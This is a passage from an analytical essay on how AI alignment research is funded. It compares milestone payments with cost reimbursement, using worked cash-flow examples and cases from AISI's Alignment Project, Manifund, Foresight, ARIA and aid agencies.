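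The Alignment Project provides some evidence that milestone reports and unconventional research can coexist. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes grants to economists who are designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and to Stanford researchers with an unusual method for making AI training more predictable. AISI could fund such work because teams report what they have done and are not paid a set price for success. This is evidence about what AISI chose to fund, and it is too early to say whether the monthly reports will push teams towards more cautious versions of their plans.

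Milestones can also lead a team to spend less time helping others. Alignment researchers mentor newcomers, check each other's results, maintain shared software and advise governments. A team that is late with a promised paper has a reason to put this work off. If the milestone made the paper count twice as much to the team, as payment did for weighing children in the nutrition charity example, the share of the team's time spent helping others would fall from a half to a third.

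Some funders pay for such work directly. Manifund's regrantors gave $50,000 to Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for AI models, and about $18,000 to maintain TransformerLens, a tool for studying the inside of models, between larger grants. These sums are small, but a regrantor who uses the software can see when it needs repair. Foresight will pay overheads, such as rent and accounting, of up to 10% of direct research costs.

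### A grant with a final milestone

Moving from repaying costs to paying for results would change a team's finances considerably. Suppose a funder awards £300,000 to a team with £60,000 in reserves, for a year's research that costs £25,000 a month. The funder pays £210,000 at the start and holds back £90,000, or 30%, until the team reaches a final milestone. DFID made the same share of its funding for UN agencies conditional, but those agencies had much larger budgets to absorb a loss.

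The team starts with £270,000 in all, so its cash runs out in month 11, even if the research goes perfectly. It needs another £30,000 to finish the year. If the funder then takes two months to check the result and the team keeps its staff, the shortfall grows to £80,000.

The funder lets the team choose between two projects. A safe project extends a known method and has a 70% chance of reaching its milestone. An exploratory project has a 30% chance. The expected final payment is

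0.7 × £90,000 = £63,000 for the safe project

0.3 × £90,000 = £27,000 for the exploratory one

The safe project is worth £36,000 more to the team, even if the field would learn more from the exploratory one. A team that cares about alignment might give up that money for better research. But if it misses the milestone, it will have spent £300,000 and received £210,000, a £90,000 loss that exceeds its reserves by £30,000. The exploratory project has a 70% chance of leaving the team in debt, so a director with staff to pay may feel unable to take it.

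The funder could make the expected payments equal by paying £210,000 instead of £90,000 for success on the exploratory project. But the team would still have a 70% chance of debt, and the funder would have to know the odds of success to set the payment. Holding back less money is simpler. If the funder held back £30,000, the team's cash would last the year, a failure would leave it with half its reserves, and the safe project's advantage would fall to £12,000.

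Another solution is to pay for a fair test of an idea, whatever the result. If the team has a 90% chance of completing the test in either project, it has no financial reason to prefer the safe one. The funder then needs a reviewer who can tell a serious test from a half-hearted one, which is probably easier than judging how much the result matters.

AISI's terms remove most of this bias because they repay the cost of both projects, but organizations still need some working capital. If AISI pays one month after the end of each month's work, the same team has to cover up to £50,000 at a time, which its reserves allow. If payment takes two months, the team needs £75,000 and runs out of money.

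AISI originally planned for the Challenge Fund to pay teams when they completed their projects. Under that plan, a team with £60,000 in reserves that spent £25,000 a month on a £200,000 project would have run out of money in month 3. After feedback from applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments to ease cash flow, "particularly for smaller organisations", and to let a wider range of teams take part.

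This is the closest thing to a documented distortion in alignment funding. It suggests that the original terms discouraged some small organizations from applying, as prefinancing did in British aid, although AISI did not say how many or how good their proposals were. Evidence that milestones have made alignment teams more cautious, led them to game a measure or drawn them away from better work would be much more informative. Without such evidence, the case against milestone funding in this field rests mostly on analogy with aid and other kinds of research.

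### The case for milestones

Some accountability is necessary, especially when the money comes from taxpayers or is pooled from several funders. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project and says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it does not influence which projects are selected. A funder that gives up control in this way needs some assurance that grantees are doing the work. A monthly report provides this with little effort if reviewers read it and the team doesn't spend days writing it.

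Milestones also let a funder stop failing projects. Suppose it funds ten £300,000 projects, and by the halfway point four are clearly going to fail. A perfect reviewer would stop those four and save £600,000, enough for two new projects. A reviewer who is right 87% of the time, as the clearest pairs in *TASTE* imply, would on average stop 3.5 failing projects and 0.8 sound ones, which is still worthwhile. A reviewer who is right 62% of the time would stop 2.5 failing projects and 2.3 sound ones. Early stopping is valuable only when the funder is good at recognizing failure. ARPA-E's project directors, who followed each team closely, had a better chance of recognizing it than an outside panel reading a short report.

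Milestones may be the only way for unknown applicants to get a large grant. Suppose a funder thinks an unfamiliar team has a one in four chance of being excellent. A £300,000 grant would produce research worth £900,000 if the team is excellent and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is £225,000, so the funder should refuse. But if the funder can pay £50,000 for a first stage that reveals how good the team is, and the other £250,000 only if the team is excellent, the expected cost falls to £112,500 and the grant becomes worthwhile. Foresight's tranches allow this kind of arrangement.

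Funders who don't judge newcomers by results often judge them by whom they know. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 through Manifund to Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and wrote that the group had applied at Nanda's request. Becker described a favourable view of another group, Lyptus Research, as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Personal knowledge of a group can be better evidence than anything in a milestone report, but it cannot help a talented researcher in a country with no alignment community.

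Regrantors limit this problem in other ways. They publish their reasons, and some disclose conflicts of interest. There are 22 of them, so an applicant overlooked by one can try another. Several supported Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs forums and a venue for the field, partly because they thought it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. A funder worried about its own bias could therefore appoint more judges instead of setting milestones.

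Milestones also do nothing for applicants who never get a first grant. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, so it rejected over 90% of applications. Unsuccessful applicants may not learn why. ARIA, for example, gives them no feedback, according to its *FAQs funding*. To help these applicants, a funder would have to use the security of milestones to make more small first grants.

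### Differences from aid

Alignment organizations and their funders usually want the same thing, more so than finance ministries and donors do. In the principal-agent model, this reduces both the benefit of paying for results and the temptation to cheat. But people who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it, as the researchers in *TASTE* did. Milestone payments may then produce little extra effort and mainly move the team towards research the funder finds promising. This helps if the funder has better judgement than the team, but does harm if the team was right.

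AISI asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen. Aid donors found this very hard to check, and it may be just as hard here. A committed team might have done the work with another funder's money, or might already have finished most of it when it applied. Reaching a milestone on time does not show whether the grant made the research happen.

Funders of alignment research often have more expertise than aid donors. AISI offers Alignment Project teams an expert researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project, and many regrantors are researchers themselves. These experts can read a team's code or ask it to rerun an experiment, while an aid official cannot easily repeat a national exam. Their expertise makes gaming harder and good advice more likely, but a funder who can observe the work itself also has less reason to pay for results. Like the verifiers of DFID's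 payments to UN agencies, an adviser who has helped shape a project may also be less independent when judging it.

The field also has few large funders. The Alignment Project combines money from 16 sources, so an applicant it rejects loses access to all of that money at once. Teams have a strong reason to report honestly, because misleading one major funder could damage their reputation with the others. But a team that expects funders to share their opinions may be just as afraid to report an honest failure. The need for renewal can then create as much pressure as a formal milestone, even without stated criteria.

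Some funders are AI companies, which might prefer milestones that help with their current products, although OpenAI argues for supporting foundational research that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail. AISI selects the projects in the Alignment Project, which gives grantees some protection from this conflict of interest.

Renewal is a good incentive only if a team can expect another round. When AISI announced the first Alignment Project awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Foresight said it was shifting the focus of its AI programme and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. A team that had chosen slower, better research in the hope of a second grant from either funder would have taken a considerable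 risk.

AI also changes much faster than most of what aid donors pay for. A vaccination is about as useful at the end of a three-year contract as at the start, but an alignment team may find that its milestone concerns a model that hardly anyone still uses. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested came out within about a year. Suppose a team agrees in January to find and fix a fault in the leading model by December, and in June a new model appears with a different fault. The team should probably switch, but under a fixed milestone it could lose the payment, and ARIA's agreement requires written consent for a change to the planned activities. AISI's monthly reviews give a team more frequent chances to propose such a change, if the reviewers treat the milestone as revisable, as ARPA-E's directors do.
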